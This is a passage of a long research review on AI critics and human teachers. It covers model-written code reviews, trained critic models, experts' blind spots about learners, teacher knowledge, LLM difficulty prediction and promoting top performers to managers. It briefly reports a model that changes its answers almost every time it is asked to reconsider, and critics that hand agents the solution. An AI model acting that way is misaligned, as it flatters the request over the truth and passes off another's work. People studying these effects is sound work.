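| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 93 of 106 (88%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 91.4% | 82.8% |

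GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failures, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs and Claude broke only three. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed. Claude kept 97% of its own correct programs and still made no net gain, because there were so few failures to fix.

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs, unlike most of the models in RealCritic. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it checks less while writing, and it did take less than half as long as Claude to write a first draft. Some of the fixes may have had little to do with reasoning. At least one only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the program.

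It is also unclear how much of this was reviewing. Claude scored 89.7% when it corrected GPT-5.5's programs and 91.4% when it wrote its own, so it may have simply solved each problem again. The study covers only two models and 116 problems, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern, which is that a reviewer weaker than the writer can easily do more harm than good.

Other 2026 studies measure how recent models criticise, but not whether the criticism helps. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared different models' reviews of the same research papers. Models from Google's Gemini 4 family reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of their reviews, GPT models in 8% to 29%, and Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 in none. GPT models mostly complained that claims went beyond the evidence. At least some of these models must be missing problems that matter, but the counts do not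 show which model's criticism an author should follow.

Some models also change their work too readily. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) asked models to reconsider their moves in word games. In Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 98.7% of the time. A model that revises nearly everything is probably responding more to the request than to any flaw it has found.

### Training a critic

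The formula also suggests how to train a critic. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic whenever the solver's next program passed its tests. They used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder as the starting model for both critic and solver, but trained only the critic.

The critic's training had two stages. In the first, a model wrote critiques after seeing which tests a program had failed, and the critic learned to produce similar critiques without seeing the test results. The second stage was reinforcement learning. On a set of difficult programming problems, the solver got 7.9% right without help and 8.4% with an untrained critic. The first stage made the critic better at telling correct programs from faulty ones, raising its F1 score, averaged over the two kinds, from 61 to 69. But the solver still got only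 8.4% right with this critic, because the new critiques led it to break more correct programs as well as fix more faulty ones.

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the judging score but raised the solver's result to 11.8%. The share of all programs that went from right to wrong fell from 3.0% to 0.9%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose from 3.5% to 4.7%. After three rounds of criticism, the solver reached 15.2%. This is the best evidence that useful criticism is partly a separate skill, because the improvement came from rewarding successful repairs, not from better judging.

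The trained critic also helped a stronger solver. GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the same problems alone, 21.0% with its own critiques and 23.0% with the trained critic's. The critic's base model solved only 7.9%, so a critic can help a solver that is better at the task than it is. On a second set of programming problems, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.4%) than with the trained one (33.4%).

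Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained even smaller critics to advise coding agents, models that work through a software task in many steps. Every five or ten steps, a critic read what the agent had done and gave general advice without writing any code. The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then sampled ten critiques at a time and trained the critics to prefer the best to the worst.

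An untrained critic with 4 billion parameters lowered the success rate of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.4% to 16.8% on 500 real software problems. The trained version raised it to 34.8%. Across six agents, the best trained critic added 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. Before training, a slightly larger critic gave nearly the same advice whatever the problem. In 330 of the 354 cases where it reported an error, its feedback was that the agent had failed to verify its work and should run the tests.

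Some of the gain came simply from agents submitting more solutions. The agent that improved most had submitted a solution to only 36% of the problems without a critic. It submitted far more with one, perhaps because the system reminded it when it was running out of steps. More submissions cannot explain the gain for GPT-OSS-120B, which had already submitted solutions to 95% of the problems without a critic.

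Gandhi and colleagues also found that critics sometimes did the agent's work for it, which they call backseat driving. When they let Claude Opus 4.6 include specific commands and code in its critiques, one agent succeeded 40.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% with general advice. But in 23 of 50 cases they examined, the agent had copied more than 30% of its submitted lines from the critic. Scoring critics only by the agent's next attempt will therefore favour those that do the work themselves. That may suit a software company, but it would be a bad way to choose a teacher, because a teacher's hint fails if it gives away the answer.

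### Does training one ability improve the other?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to directly testing whether practice at solving problems improves supervision. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, they gave each of three sizes of Qwen2.5 two separate courses of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, each lasting 1,000 steps. One course rewarded only correct answers, and the other rewarded only correct verdicts on the model's own solutions, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch.

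The researchers then tested solving on six mathematics benchmarks, and judging on solutions by a different model. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
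| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to judge produced solvers about as good as training to solve did. Training to solve had no consistent effect on judging. It barely changed the smallest model's judging, made the middle model's worse, and improved the largest model's nearly as much as training to judge did. The paper concludes that better solving does not bring better judging, but the largest model is an exception. With only three model sizes, we can't tell whether that exception is due to chance or the start of a trend.

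The gains in solving were modest. When the smallest model answered each question many times and took the most common answer, it solved 52.2% of one benchmark before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The judges' solutions were much shorter than the solvers', about a quarter of the length for the largest model. When given the beginning of a solution containing a planted error, the model trained to judge also recovered and reached the right answer more often than the one trained to solve.

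One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that judging a solution usually includes solving the problem. A model that works out the answer to check a solution practises both skills, and a reward for correct verdicts also favours correct working. A model being trained to solve problems doesn't have to assess finished solutions. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, found a similar effect without reinforcement learning. They trained three models with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 critiques that GPT-4o had written of other models' solutions, many of which were wrong. They also trained the same models to imitate solutions. On six mathematics benchmarks, training on critiques beat the best version of imitation training by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 percentage points.

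The largest of these gains is partly due to weak results from imitation, which raised that model's average only from 37.4% to 38.2%, while training on critiques raised it to 48.6%. GPT-4o's critiques can also include correct working, which would teach solving directly. But the models that imitated GPT-4o's own solutions did worse, so the correct working cannot explain the whole gain. Wang and colleagues measured only solving, so their results don't show whether the models became better critics.

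Training in judging and criticism therefore seems to improve solving more reliably than training in solving improves judging and criticism. The evidence comes from small models and mostly from mathematics, and none of these experiments trained a model only to solve and then measured whether its critiques led to better repairs. Practice at using criticism may also improve first attempts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gave a solver feedback over several rounds and rewarded only its final answer, but its first answers also improved, even with no critic present.

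Developers can benefit from improving both abilities, even if one helps the other. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a trained model and its untrained version in two roles, writing repairs to software and choosing which repair to submit. The system fixed 31.9% of problems with the untrained model in both roles, 36.5% when the trained model only chose, 38.5% when it only wrote, and 43.0% when it did both. The combined gain of 11.1 percentage points is almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains.

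## What experts misjudge about learners, and what teachers know besides the subject

Critics respond to existing work, but teachers also have to anticipate mistakes. To choose what to explain first or which exercise to set, teachers have to predict what learners will find hard. People who know a subject well often predict this badly because of the expert blind spot.

### The same algebra problem in three forms

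Much of the evidence comes from school algebra. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, gave American high-school students problems in three forms. In one story problem, Ted multiplies his hourly wage as a waiter by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90, and students have to find his wage. The word equation keeps the arithmetic but drops the situation, so students read that multiplying some number by 6 and then adding 66 gives 81.9. The symbolic equation is x × 6 + 66 = 81.90. Students can solve all three by subtracting 66 and dividing by 6, which gives 2.65.

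Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, asked 67 high-school mathematics teachers and 35 education researchers to predict how hard students would find problems written as stories and as equations. A majority of each group predicted that the story problems would be harder. The usual argument is that students must turn a story into an equation before they can solve it, so a story problem involves all the work of the equation and more.

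In fact, the students found the symbolic equations hardest. A group of 76 students solved 66% of the story problems, 62% of the word equations and 43% of the symbolic equations. A second group of 171 students solved 70%, 61% and 42%.

The students' written work shows where the teachers' argument fails. When the starting number was unknown, as in Ted's problem, students translated the story into algebra only 5% of the time. Half the time they worked backwards, subtracting the tips from the total and dividing the rest by the hours. Others guessed a wage, tried it and adjusted. When students were given the symbolic equation instead, they left it blank 32% of the time. Familiar settings such as wages and doughnuts helped only when the numbers were decimals, so the main obstacle seems to have been reading the notation.

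These problems were simple, with two operations and a single x. Working backwards doesn't solve problems with x on both sides, such as 5.8x − 25 = 5.5x, and for those the equation may well be the easier form. So the teachers' belief might be true of later algebra but wrong about beginners.

### Do teachers who know more mathematics predict worse?

In a second study, *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development* (2000), Nathan and Koedinger had 105 teachers rank six kinds of problem from easiest to hardest: the three forms above, each with either the starting number or the result unknown. *Expert Blind Spot*, by Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, compares the rankings with students' results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The middle-school teachers scored 0.73, equivalent to getting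 13 of the 15 pairs right, while the high-school teachers, who had studied more mathematics, scored 0.

But high-school teachers differ from middle-school teachers in other ways, including the books they teach from. Koedinger and Nathan cite an analysis of ten textbooks, nine of which introduced new topics with symbols and used stories later, often as challenge problems. A teacher who assumed that textbooks go from easy to hard would make the same mistake even without being an expert.

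In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), Mitchell Nathan and Anthony Petrosino avoided part of this difficulty by studying 48 trainee secondary teachers. Those with more advanced mathematical education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve word equations and story problems. This held regardless of the trainees' programme or what they planned to teach.

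A sample of 48 can show that such a relationship probably exists, but gives little idea of its size. If the correlation in a sample of that size were 0.3, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.54. The study also measured beliefs, so it doesn't show whether these trainees' future pupils would learn less. *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge* (Lo, 2006) also reports that the trainees who had taken more advanced mathematics had taken fewer courses on how to teach it. Too little training in teaching could therefore explain the result just as well as too much mathematics.

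Lo repeated the study with 40 trainees and measured their knowledge with an algebra test instead of by the courses they had taken. Those with higher scores were again significantly more likely to rank the symbolic problems as easier. But one trainee Lo interviewed, called Trevor in the study, scored high on the test and still ranked the verbal problems as easier. Knowing a lot of algebra seems to make the blind spot more likely but not inevitable.

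### The curse of knowledge

In 1989, the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber described a similar problem outside schools. They noted that economic theory usually assumes well-informed people can work out what less-informed people will think. In their experiments, people who had seen companies' actual earnings predicted the forecasts of others who had not. Their predictions leaned towards the actual figures, even though they would have earned more by ignoring those figures. Trading in a market reduced the error by about half. The economists called this bias the "curse of knowledge", and psychologists took up the term.

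People can make this error without years of study. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, the psychologists Jonathan Tullis and Brennen Feder had people study trivia questions and estimate, over several rounds, what percentage of novices would know each answer. The participants' own knowledge consistently affected their estimates. Tullis and Feder distinguish between expecting too many correct answers overall and misjudging which questions are harder than others. The high-school algebra teachers made the second mistake. A teacher who makes only the first will go too fast but still present topics in a sensible order.

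In one experiment in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999), Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take to learn tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. The experts underestimated the time most. People who choose to use a device a lot may also differ from others in other ways, so Hinds ran another experiment that controlled how much experience people got with a task. Those who got more experience also predicted less accurately, which is good evidence that experience itself causes the error. Techniques meant to correct the experts' underestimates helped little.

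Hinds suggested that people with a moderate amount of experience may predict best. Beginners are also biased, at least about their own learning. In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011) found that people who had just tried a new product expected to take longer to master it than they did.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

One explanation is that practised steps become automatic. Nathan and colleagues note that automatic steps leave little trace in memory, so experts who think aloud report less of what they do than novices do. To read x × 6 + 66 = 81.90, a student has to know that x stands for a number, that the multiplication comes before the addition, and that the equals sign means the two sides are equal. An algebra teacher no longer notices these steps, and one told the researchers that students could solve such equations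 "without thinking".

Experts also organise a subject around its general principles, and may assume that learners should start with them. Nathan and colleagues blame this assumption for the failure of the "New Math", an American reform that began in the 1950s and based school mathematics on set theory and number theory. University mathematicians found these ideas clarifying because they already knew the mathematics that the ideas organised. But critics also complained that teachers had received too little training in the new curriculum, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the choice of ideas.

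A third possibility is that people can't set aside what they know. This would explain the trivia results, since nobody develops automatic habits from a few minutes with a list of questions. But it explains the algebra rankings poorly. The answer to Ted's problem is 2.65 in all three forms, so a teacher misled only by knowing the answer should have underestimated the difficulty of all three. Something else must lead teachers to rank the equation as easier than the story, such as fluency with symbols or a textbook that starts with equations.

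### What teachers know besides the subject

In 1986 the education researcher Lee Shulman used the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for knowledge of how a particular subject is learned and taught, as distinct from knowledge of the subject or of teaching in general. A subject expert may lack it. It includes the examples and analogies that make an idea clear, and the mistaken ideas that students commonly bring to a topic. A mathematician may understand fractions thoroughly without knowing that many children think 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4.

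Nathan and colleagues describe Pamela Grossman's study of six English teachers who all knew literature and grammar well. Only three had trained as teachers. When all six chose books for an imaginary class of 14- and 15-year-olds, 78% of the trained teachers' choices were fiction for adolescents, while 72% of the untrained teachers' choices came from the literary canon. One of the untrained teachers made no distinction between English as a university discipline and English as a school subject. The comparison suggests that teacher training helps, but it can't show that expertise does harm, because all six teachers were experts.

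Deborah Ball, Heather Hill and others later detailed what such knowledge consists of in mathematics, and called it mathematical knowledge for teaching. In Ball's subtraction example, 307 − 168, getting the answer takes only ordinary mathematical knowledge. Working out whether a child's unusual method would work for any pair of numbers is also mathematics, but few people other than teachers need to do it. Recognising a common mistake takes knowledge of students, and choosing the next example takes knowledge of teaching. With the knowledge divided this way, researchers could write tests for teachers and check whether the scores predicted what pupils learned.

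### Do pupils learn more from teachers who have this knowledge?

Hill, Rowan and Ball (2005) gave such a test to about 700 teachers in 115 American elementary schools. In one sample question, a pupil works out 35 × 25 by adding 25, 150, 100 and 600, and the teacher has to decide whether the method works for all whole numbers. It does, because the four numbers are 5 × 5, 5 × 30, 20 × 5 and 20 × 30. The researchers then followed the progress of 1,190 first-graders and 1,773 third-graders.

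Pupils learned more from teachers who scored higher, after the researchers allowed for differences between pupils and for teachers' qualifications and experience. The effect was modest. For each standard deviation in the teacher's score (roughly the difference between an average teacher and one at the 84th percentile), pupils made about half to two-thirds of a month's extra progress in a year. In first grade, most of the difference was between the least knowledgeable teachers and everyone else.

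The American test mixed knowledge of mathematics with knowledge of how to teach it, but COACTIV, a German project, measured the two separately. To test knowledge of mathematics, the researchers asked teachers, for example, whether 0.999… equals 1 and why. To test knowledge of how to teach it, called pedagogical content knowledge, they asked teachers to explain in as many ways as possible why (−1) × (−1) = 1, or to give an example of a parallelogram whose area students would struggle to find with the usual formula.

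*Teachers' mathematical knowledge, cognitive activation in the classroom, and student progress* (2010) reports the main results, which cover 181 teachers and 4,353 Grade 10 students. With students' earlier achievement held constant, teachers' pedagogical content knowledge explained 39% of the variance in achievement between classes. Teachers who had more of it set more demanding tasks and gave students more support. Knowledge of mathematics alone predicted progress less well. This is strong evidence against the belief that knowing a subject is enough to teach it, which *Rethinking Formalisms in Formal Education* (Nathan, 2005) describes as widespread among educators. But neither the American nor the German researchers assigned teachers to classes at random, so the results may partly reflect better teachers having classes that would have progressed faster anyway.

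### The case for knowing the subject

The German results are also the best evidence against a strong version of the blind-spot thesis, that advanced study generally damages people's understanding of learners. Scores on the two kinds of knowledge correlated at about 0.79, so teachers who knew more mathematics usually knew more about teaching it. Those qualified for the academic schools had studied much more mathematics at university and scored higher on both tests, whereas they should have done worse on the questions about teaching if the thesis were true.

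The mathematician Hung-Hsi Wu, whom Lo cites, argued that trainees with more subject knowledge are better placed to develop pedagogical knowledge later. This is plausible, since a teacher can't think of three explanations for why two negatives make a positive without knowing three reasons why it is true. In the United States the more common problem may be too little mathematics. EdSurge's *In Elementary School, Many Teachers Have a Shaky Grasp of Math* (2025) reports that the best training programmes often include three courses on mathematics and one on teaching it. Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, a researcher interviewed for the article, doubts that one course on teaching is enough.

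Both sides can be right, because their evidence concerns different people and different outcomes. The blind-spot studies examined how further mathematics affected the judgement of trainees who could already do the algebra they would teach. Many elementary teachers are unsure of the mathematics in their own lessons, and learning it would probably help them. Judging the difficulty of equations is also only one of the hundreds of judgements a teacher makes in a year, and a strong mathematician who gets it wrong may make up for it elsewhere.

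### Can language models tell what people find hard?

Exam boards usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on hundreds of people. A language model that could predict the result would save them a lot of money, and testing this also shows whether models misjudge what learners find hard, as experts can. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions and answers from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two halves of the SAT, an American college admissions test. The models estimated how hard each question was, and the researchers measured how closely the ranking of those estimates matched the ranking by real difficulty. Here are six of the models.

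| Model | Questions it answered correctly | Correlation with human difficulty, all four tests | SAT mathematics only | Medical exam only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

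In Li and colleagues' averages for all 21 models, those that answered more questions correctly were generally better at predicting difficulty. The correlation was about 0.9, and the weakest solvers were almost useless as predictors. The relationship disappeared only among models that solved more than about 90% of the questions. Li and colleagues conclude that high performance often gets in the way of estimating difficulty, which they call the curse of knowledge, but their averages give more support to the opposite view.

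GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-32B both solved about 92% of the SAT mathematics questions, but Qwen predicted the questions' difficulty far better. Greater skill therefore can't explain GPT-5's poor predictions, even though they look like an expert's blind spot.

There is stronger evidence that models can't set aside what they know. More than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the medical questions that people found hardest, so the questions a model gets wrong are a poor guide to the ones people get wrong. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer the medical questions as a weak student, its score fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. Averaging its difficulty estimates over several such roles raised their correlation with actual difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47, though probably by smoothing out random errors.

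Newer models predict difficulty better in some studies but not in others. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 5 on part of the same medical exam and on an exam for physician assistants. It reached 0.44 and 0.49, better than GPT-5's 0.36 and well above the 0.25 that won a 2024 competition on the medical questions. Google's Gemma 4 also did much better than the slightly smaller Gemma 3. But *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty best on a reading and writing test, while the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as too easy.

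Xiong and colleagues found that models judged difficulty better when asked which of two questions was harder than when asked to rate each question separately. On the medical exam, the correlation between Gemma 4's judgments and the questions' actual difficulty rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Gemma 4 picked the harder question only about 64% of the time overall, but more than 80% of the time when the two questions differed most in difficulty.

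### Do weaker models make better imitation students?

Another approach is to have a model simulate a class and count how many of the simulated students get each question right. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, did this with 631 mathematics questions from a national test of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked models directly what percentage of students would succeed, the answers were almost unrelated to the real results. With 300 simulated students of varying ability, the correlation with real success rates reached 0.78 for one Gemma model in grade 12.

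That model solved only 74% of the questions itself, whereas Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% and simulated students less well. Acquaye and colleagues infer that a model must find the questions hard itself to imitate struggling students. But the best results came from the Gemma family, and something about how Google trained those models could explain the results just as well as their weaker mathematics could. Outside that family, a small Llama model solved 81% of the questions and reached correlations of only 0.42 to 0.44, while a small Qwen model solved 93% and reached 0.58 to 0.62.

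*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) found that a weaker model can also be the more overconfident one. The study used recordings of ten students thinking aloud while they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software, and had models estimate the chance that each student would get the next step right. The students got about 36% of the 630 steps right. GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 69%, rising to 83% when it was also given the problem and the tutor's feedback. Under the same two conditions, the estimates from WizardLM-2, a much smaller model, averaged 82% and 91%. Both models were close to chance at predicting which steps students would get wrong.

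Borchers and colleagues compare this with the expert blind spot, and suggest that models learn mostly from polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and confusion. When GPT-4.1 continued a student's thoughts, it followed even a remark as short as "Two atoms" with a full explanation of the problem. If they are right, a weaker model would have the same fault because it learned from the same kind of text, so making models worse at chemistry would not fix it.

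Predicting which mistake a student will make seems harder still. In the simulated classrooms, the most common wrong answer was the same as in real classrooms on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. A random pick among the wrong answers would match 33% of the time with four options and 25% with five. Models do better when they know what the student chose. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 explained why students often picked particular wrong answers on national mathematics and science tests, and its explanations agreed well with those of experienced science teachers. Explaining a mistake is closer to a tutor's job than predicting one, because a tutor can usually see the student's answer.

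## Top performers as advisers, coaches and managers

Unlike teachers, who usually train for their work, people who advise, coach or manage others often get the job because they were good at something else. A company may make its best salesperson a sales manager, or a team may hire a retired star as coach. Researchers have studied how well this works in word games, sales teams, basketball and universities, and their results conflict.

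### Tips from the best players

The psychologists David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied advice in *Tips From the Top* (2022), a series of experiments with 8,693 adults. The main task was Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find words by joining neighbouring letters on a 4-by-4 board. In the first experiment, more than 1,100 people played three rounds and then said whose advice they would like, and most chose the best players.

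The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice—They Just Give More* describes a test of whether this preference was wise. The researchers had 100 people play six rounds, write advice for future players and rate its quality. The best players believed they had written the best advice. Another 2,085 people then played six rounds. After the first, some received advice from one of the 100, chosen at random, and the rest received none.

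Scores rose after the advice, but on average the best players' advice helped no more than anyone else's. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, because it kept the best players from systematically getting more promising pupils. A similar experiment with darts gave similar results.

Recipients still thought the best players' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses rated the advice on seven properties, including how articulate, authoritative and obvious it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful recipients found the advice, but that number was unrelated to how much they improved. The best players had written more suggestions, which recipients apparently mistook for better advice.

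Appearances also matter when people revise an estimate after hearing someone else's. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 148 has given the advice a weight of 48%. According to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, that was the average weight for advisers who seemed to give high-quality advice, compared with 32% for those who seemed to give poor advice. An adviser's apparent accuracy predicted whether people took the advice, but actual accuracy did not.

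Levari and colleagues suggest several reasons why the best players' advice was no better. Skilled people may no longer think about the basics (a form of the expert blind spot), may explain themselves badly, or may offer more suggestions than a beginner can use. Much of the skill may also be impossible to pass on in a note. For example, a large vocabulary helps at Word Scramble, but a beginner can't acquire one from a list of tips.

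The researchers leave open that an adviser's performance sometimes matters. Young (2022) explains in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that their experiments tested advice on how to do something, but people sometimes only want to know what to do. A billionaire who can't teach anyone to invest may still name a share worth buying. Young adds that recipients, who had only five minutes of play left, might have benefited from a longer list of advice if they had had more time to use it. The advisers were ordinary people who had played six rounds, so the results are little evidence of how well someone with 20 years of practice would advise.

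### Do good salespeople make good managers?

In 1969, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published *The Peter Principle*, a satire in which every employee "tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Economists now use the name for the more modest idea that firms promote people who are good at their current jobs over those who would make the best managers.

In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested the principle with records from 131 American firms that used the same sales-tracking software. The records covered 38,843 sales workers between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month.

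Judging the managers is harder, because a manager with a talented team will have good sales figures whatever the manager does. The researchers therefore estimated each manager's value added, which is the manager's effect on subordinates' sales. In simplified form, their model is

log(sales) = worker + manager + firm in that month + experience + error.

The calculation relies on people who work under more than one manager. If several salespeople switch managers and each then sells about 10% more relative to the rest of the firm in the same months, the new manager's value added is about 10% higher than the old one's. A manager gets no credit for inheriting good salespeople or for a month in which the whole firm did well.

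For every doubling of a manager's own earlier sales, subordinates' sales were 6.1% lower. A typical manager had five subordinates, so the team lost nearly a third of one person's sales. But the relationship was weak. Earlier sales accounted for less than 2% of the variation in value added, partly because value added is a noisy measure. The result also narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The relationship was slightly stronger, and statistically significant, among managers who took over teams of people they had not worked with before.

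Benson and colleagues found that, among the salespeople whom firms promoted, better sellers made worse managers. The economist Edward Lazear's explanation for disappointing promotions doesn't account for this. He proposed that an outstanding year usually involves some luck, so even the right choice for manager may do less well afterwards. In his account, the best sellers would still make the best managers.

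### How selection can create a negative correlation

That last qualification matters because nobody can observe how the other 37,000 workers would have performed as managers. Suppose a firm has 400 salespeople. Half sell well, half would manage well, and the two abilities are unrelated. The firm promotes everyone who has at least one of these abilities.

| | Would lead well | Would lead badly |
|---|---|---|
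| Sells well | 100, all promoted | 100, all promoted |
| Sells badly | 100, all promoted | 100, none promoted |

In the whole workforce of 400, half of the good sellers and half of the bad sellers would lead well. Among the 300 new managers, half of the good sellers lead well, but all of the bad sellers do, because leading well was the only way a bad seller could get the job. The correlation between selling and leading is zero in the whole workforce and −0.5 among the managers. The promotion rule created this negative correlation, but someone who studied only the managers might conclude that selling ability makes people worse leaders.

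Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases. A firm that wanted only good managers would hold everybody to the same standard, so strong sellers who barely got promoted should manage about as well as weak sellers who barely did. If the firm lowers the standard for strong sellers, the borderline strong sellers should manage worse than the borderline weak ones. To identify these cases, the researchers used the fact that firms promote more people in some months than in others. Someone promoted in a busy month who would have missed out in a quiet one is a borderline case.

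Borderline managers from the top third of sellers reduced their subordinates' sales by about 40% compared with an average manager. Those from the middle third made almost no difference, and those from the bottom third raised sales by about 85%. Effects this large are hard to believe, and the figure for the bottom third is especially imprecise. The direction is more credible, because differences this large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000 if the three groups led equally well.

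The study is therefore good evidence that these firms could have had better managers by promoting fewer top sellers. It can't show that being good at selling makes anyone a worse manager, and it is weaker evidence about the workforce as a whole. The researchers estimated how unpromoted workers would have managed, and again found that better sellers would do worse. But they had to assume that the firms knew nothing relevant about the candidates beyond the records, and that the remaining differences between people followed a bell curve. On those assumptions, choosing the most promising manager in each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%.

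Firms might not gain that much in practice, because promotion is also a reward. When a firm promoted someone who had sold less than a teammate, the teammate was 23 percentage points less likely to still be at the firm a year later. Firms also gave sales less weight in promotion decisions where managers had larger teams, which suggests they knew about the problem and tolerated it to some extent.

Promoted workers who had shared sales with more colleagues tended to have higher value added as managers, although firms were more likely to promote people who worked alone. The researchers call the link between collaboration and value added suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only borderline cases.

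### Basketball stars as coaches

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) followed 68 head coaches over the seven seasons from 1996–97 to 2002–03. In the table below, an all-star is someone the league chose at least once for its annual game between leading players. The last two columns cover only coaches who were new to their teams.

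| Coach's playing career | Coaches | Games won, all seasons | Games won in the season before a new coach | Games won in the new coach's first season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 26 | 44.5% | 40.4% | 35.4% |
| Played, never an all-star | 26 | 48.8% | 38.7% | 39.1% |
| All-star | 16 | 53.3% | 46.4% | 49.5% |

In their first seasons, coaches who had been all-stars won 14 percentage points more of their games than coaches who had never played in the league. But the all-stars had taken over teams that were already winning 6 percentage points more of their games. The remaining 8 points are still a large difference, though the comparison includes only 13 new coaches who had been all-stars and 17 who had never played in the league.

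Goodall and colleagues also compared coaches after adjusting for each team's player payroll, as a guide to how good the players were, and in some versions for lasting differences between teams. Having a former all-star as coach was worth between 5.9 and 11.4 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. They estimated that replacing a coach who had never played with one who had been an all-star five times would move a typical team up about six places in a league of 29.

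Teams and coaches choose each other, so good teams may attract famous coaches. The researchers tried to account for this with instruments, which are facts that should predict a coach's playing record without otherwise affecting results. The coach's height predicted playing record especially well, but the researchers recorded height as zero for anyone who had not played in the NBA. This instrument therefore largely measures whether the coach had played, and it does little to rule out that better teams attract former players.

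The selection problem in the sales study probably also affects the basketball result, making the link between playing and coaching success look weaker than it is. Someone who never played in the NBA needs some other strength to be hired as a head coach there, most obviously a talent for coaching. That should make the non-players look better than they would if teams chose coaches at random, yet they won the fewest games.

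### Competent bosses and productive scholars

Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Oswald looked at more ordinary workplaces in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (2017), using surveys of workers in the United States and Britain. One question was whether the worker's boss could do the worker's job if necessary. A boss's technical competence predicted job satisfaction more strongly than anything else they measured. Satisfaction also tended to rise when a boss's competence rose, even if the worker stayed in the same job.

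Following the same workers over time makes it less likely that the result only reflects cheerful people giving positive answers. But when workers rate their own boss, those who start to enjoy work more may also start to rate the boss more highly. Having a boss who understands the job may also make workers happier without making them any better at it.

Goodall makes a similar case for universities in the podcast transcript *Why Technical Experts Make Great Leaders*, saying that presidents who gave up research early in their careers were associated with the worst-performing institutions in a study of 400. This could easily be because the best universities can hire the most distinguished scholars.

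Research ability seems to matter much less in the classroom. John Hattie and Herbert Marsh combined 58 studies of university staff in *The Relationship Between Research and Teaching* (1996) and found an average correlation of 0.06 between research and teaching. The amount someone had published would therefore explain less than 0.4% of the variation in how well they taught, which was usually measured by students' ratings. The correlation may be lower among staff than among everyone who might have applied, if universities hire some people for their research and others for their teaching. Research also takes time that a lecturer could spend preparing classes.

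### Why the results differ

| Setting | Measure of the helper's own ability | Measure of success | How helpers got the role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | Score over six rounds | Recipients' scores | Researchers assigned the advice at random | Better players' advice was no more useful |
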